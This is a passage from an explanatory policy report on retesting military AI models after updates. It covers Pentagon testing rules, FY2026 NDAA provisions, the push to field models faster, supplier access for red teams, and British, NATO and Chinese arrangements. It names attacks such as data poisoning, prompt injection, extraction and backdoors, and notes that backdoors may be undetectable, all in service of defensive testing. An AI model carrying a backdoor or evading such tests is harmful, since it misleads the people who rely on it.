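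The researchers then adapted the attack and the captioning software to military vehicles, and the combined score rose to 46%. The second target model had the same design as the first and almost the same accuracy, so the better tools probably caused most of the rise. A unit that updated its attack programs and its drone model in the same month could mistake an improvement in the test for a deterioration in the model. To avoid this, it should run the old and new attack programs on both versions of the model.

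Automated tests can still be slow. One type of inversion attack took between 12 and 48 hours, depending on its settings, on a computer with two graphics processors. That is acceptable for a model that changes monthly but not for one that changes daily. A unit that retrains its model daily would have to run the slow tests only on selected versions and accept that the others are used without them.

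### Who can order what in the Pentagon

In the Pentagon, the authority to act on a finding is divided among several people. The program manager, who is responsible for buying and maintaining a system, must plan to test it after it is fielded. Under the manual, that plan must include the criteria that trigger new tests and address how to update the model as missions change. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model and which tests follow each retraining.

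The manual also requires live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives enemy action, to include data poisoning, evasion and extraction attacks. Test organisations must support monitoring of fielded systems, for example with automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. These rules match most of the cycle in the drone example, but the manual leaves the trigger criteria to each program and sets no deadline for acting on a finding. It tasks testers with evaluating and reporting, but does not itself give them the power to withdraw a fielded model.

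The Pentagon's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes the role of a second official, the authorising official, who decides whether the cybersecurity risk of running a system with AI is acceptable. If a scan reveals a serious flaw in the software or hardware that supports a model, administrators fix it and data scientists retest the model in case the fix has affected it. If the flaw remains, the official can refuse authorisation or explain in writing why the system should run anyway. The official can also accept a system without security monitoring, but has to justify that decision in writing.

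Under the guide, a monthly update could go ahead fairly quickly, because adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The team still has to assess the new model, and the authorising official decides whether the risk has changed enough to need a new decision. Security reviews are required at least once a year. In September 2025 the Pentagon (2025) announced a new framework meant to monitor cyber risk continuously.

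Much of the guide is advice, and it does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation. Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. Responsibility for the striped tarpaulin problem could therefore be unclear. A security scan would find no faulty code or intruder, so the authorising official might regard the misses as a performance problem, while the program manager might regard them as an enemy attack and therefore a security problem. The commander can restrict flights but may have no money or engineers for a repair.

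The simplest solution would be to name one person for each system who receives every finding and can suspend the model until the others have decided. This person would sometimes suspend a model that was safe enough, so the commander should be able to overrule the suspension for an urgent mission, provided the commander records the reason.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress has begun to write some of these duties into law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that took effect on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for AI. It also required the Pentagon to review its current practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline.

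The policy required by Section 1512 must cover a system's whole life and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The section lists threats such as model tampering, extraction, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the policy must also address data poisoning. The section does not use that term, but its standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which would reasonably include poisoning. The section sets no interval for repeating tests and does not mention red teams.

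Other sections of the same act affect the cycle too:

- Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a specified certification.
- Section 1513 orders security requirements for buying AI. According to a summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon has to weigh the costs of these requirements against their benefits.
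- Section 1521 introduces mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-based software.
- Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures and security requirements.

It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon will apply the assessment framework. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that the framework might focus less on safety in practice than the text of the law suggests. Lawfare sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

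The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee version of May 2026, would go further with a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Staff would have to promptly report any exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission and any near miss that could have caused serious harm. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

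Under this proposal, a central official would decide whether a case needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. In a department-wide case, someone would have to confirm that the planned countermeasures were in place before units could continue using the system. In a program-level case, the official could coordinate retesting or restrictions but would not have to. The drones that miss striped tarpaulins could therefore keep flying unless the official classed the case as department-wide, for example because other units used the same training data.

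The bill reuses section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different provisions, which makes the two acts easy to confuse. Its section 1512 would create a process, including adversarial testing, for putting new AI systems on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release. Its section 1513 would require new rules for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences the use of force, including rules for rapidly revalidating these systems. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a final version was still under way. None of these proposals is law yet, and negotiators may change or drop them.

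### Speed against evaluation

While Congress has added duties, the Pentagon's leadership has tried to remove obstacles. Its January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, according to a War on the Rocks commentary.

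The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot waive operational tests that federal law requires, or the duties in the 2026 act. But the testing manual is the Pentagon's own policy, so the board could probably waive any of the manual's AI rules that no law requires, such as the plan for tests after fielding or the separate test data that developers never see. The manual lets the director of the operational test office approve exceptions for programs the office oversees. It is unclear whether the board or the director would prevail if they disagreed.

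The case for faster fielding is strong. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation to run software on a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months, and it calls the removal of earlier barriers "long overdue". In Ukraine, an advantage may last only weeks. A commander who waits a year for a better detector keeps losing people to vehicles it would have found. Testing could also be quicker. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to systems with AI, because a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger a crew.

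The opposing argument is that the Pentagon can now field models faster than it can evaluate them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office (DOT&E) roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts. According to War on the Rocks, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. This affects weapons in particular because the directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the National Academies, tells the office to evaluate whether those "under DOT&E oversight" have passed realistic tests that include enemy action. If a program leaves the list, the armed service that owns it still has its own testers, but the central office no longer has to check their work.

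The Chief Digital and AI Office, which has taken over part of the task, has also lost staff. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models and has far too little capacity to evaluate generative AI independently. In 2024, the latest year with public figures, Project Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has since narrowed.

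This judgement comes from a commentary, not an audit, and some new capacity is appearing. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, describes a task force that will assess how the Pentagon and the NSA can safely run commercial models on their most secret networks. Its technical experts will come mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. But the task force is meant to speed up deployment, so it may not repeatedly attack models already in use.

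The dispute is partly about two separate problems, slow approval and a lack of people who know how to attack a model. A waiver can help only with the first. Suppose a red team needs 14 days to look for the worst weaknesses. Skipping the test would shorten a year-long authorisation process by about 4%, and the Pentagon could save far more time by cutting paperwork while keeping the test. Under the 30-day rule, however, the same test would take almost half the time available. Testers could fit it in more easily if they started before the public release, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

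### What suppliers would have to provide

The Pentagon's manual illustrates the access testers need. It directs test organisations to help write contracts that give them the developer's training and validation data, the model's design and weights, the training settings, and access to the developer's computing environment. The manual excludes generative AI, so these access rules do not cover the commercial language models on GenAI.mil.

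Different kinds of access make different tests possible:

| What the supplier provides | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Answers to their prompts, with the same settings as real users | Try prompt injection and look for dangerous errors |
| Advance notice of changes, and a version that stays fixed | Repeat earlier attacks and compare versions |
| Logs of prompts, retrieved documents and answers | Reproduce a problem that a user has reported |
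| The weights, or supervised use of them | Calculate stronger attacks and search for backdoors |
| Records of the training data and tests of the filters | Judge how easily an opponent could have poisoned the model |

Suppliers have good reasons to resist the last two. Weights are among their most valuable property, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them. Government testers could instead work on the supplier's own machines or in a secure facility where nobody can copy the files. Even with the weights, testers could not prove that a model has no backdoor, as the research on undetectable backdoors showed.

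Advance notice, a fixed version of the model and usable logs would burden the supplier much less than weights and data records, and would let the Pentagon run most of the cycle. They would be a sensible minimum for every contract. The Pentagon could demand weights and data records only for models that influence the use of force. The incident programme proposed for 2027 would help a little, since it calls for timely access to logs, system data and "model information" when someone investigates a problem, but it would not guarantee access for routine tests.

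On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. This improves its bargaining position, because it can turn to another company if one refuses to give testers access. But it also means many more models and versions to test, and the commentary reports no matching increase in evaluation staff.

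Recent contract disputes have concerned how the military may use a model, not how it may test one. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict the Pentagon's use of their technology. War on the Rocks accepts that leaving such policy decisions to companies is problematic, but argues that the government's claim to decide alone is weaker if it cannot check the models itself. The memorandum also called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts. It did not direct funding to assurance, the work of making sure models are reliable and controllable, or assign that work to an office.

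A supplier that allows the military to use its model for any purpose may still only let testers send prompts and read the answers. The Pentagon would therefore have to negotiate access for testing separately, preferably before a unit depends on the model.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence has put many of its requirements for dependable AI into a single directive, JSP 936, published in November 2024. The directive covers a system from planning through testing to use, and makes named senior officers in defence organisations responsible for AI. This could prevent the gap in the Pentagon's arrangements, where a detector's failure to spot a vehicle may count as neither a security problem nor a performance problem. But a named officer still needs engineers, test time and a contract that gives access to the model, so it is unclear from the directive alone how quickly a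 British unit could replace a faulty detector.

NATO faces a different problem, because its members own most of the alliance's weapons and decide for themselves when to field or withdraw them. In 2021 it adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluating AI, which could be most useful for sharing findings. If several members bought the same drone, one country could test it against the striped tarpaulin and warn the others. But members would have to reveal weaknesses in their own equipment, and NATO could not order a national force to stop using the model.

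China has published far less about its practice. Its 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a UN conference, called on states to improve their ability to assess the safety of AI and to keep weapons under human control, so that people can suspend them at any time. The paper does not specify who in the Chinese armed forces tests a model after an update, or who can withdraw it. The omission may reflect secrecy more than a lack of testing, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether China's armed forces find and repair such weaknesses faster or more slowly than the Pentagon.
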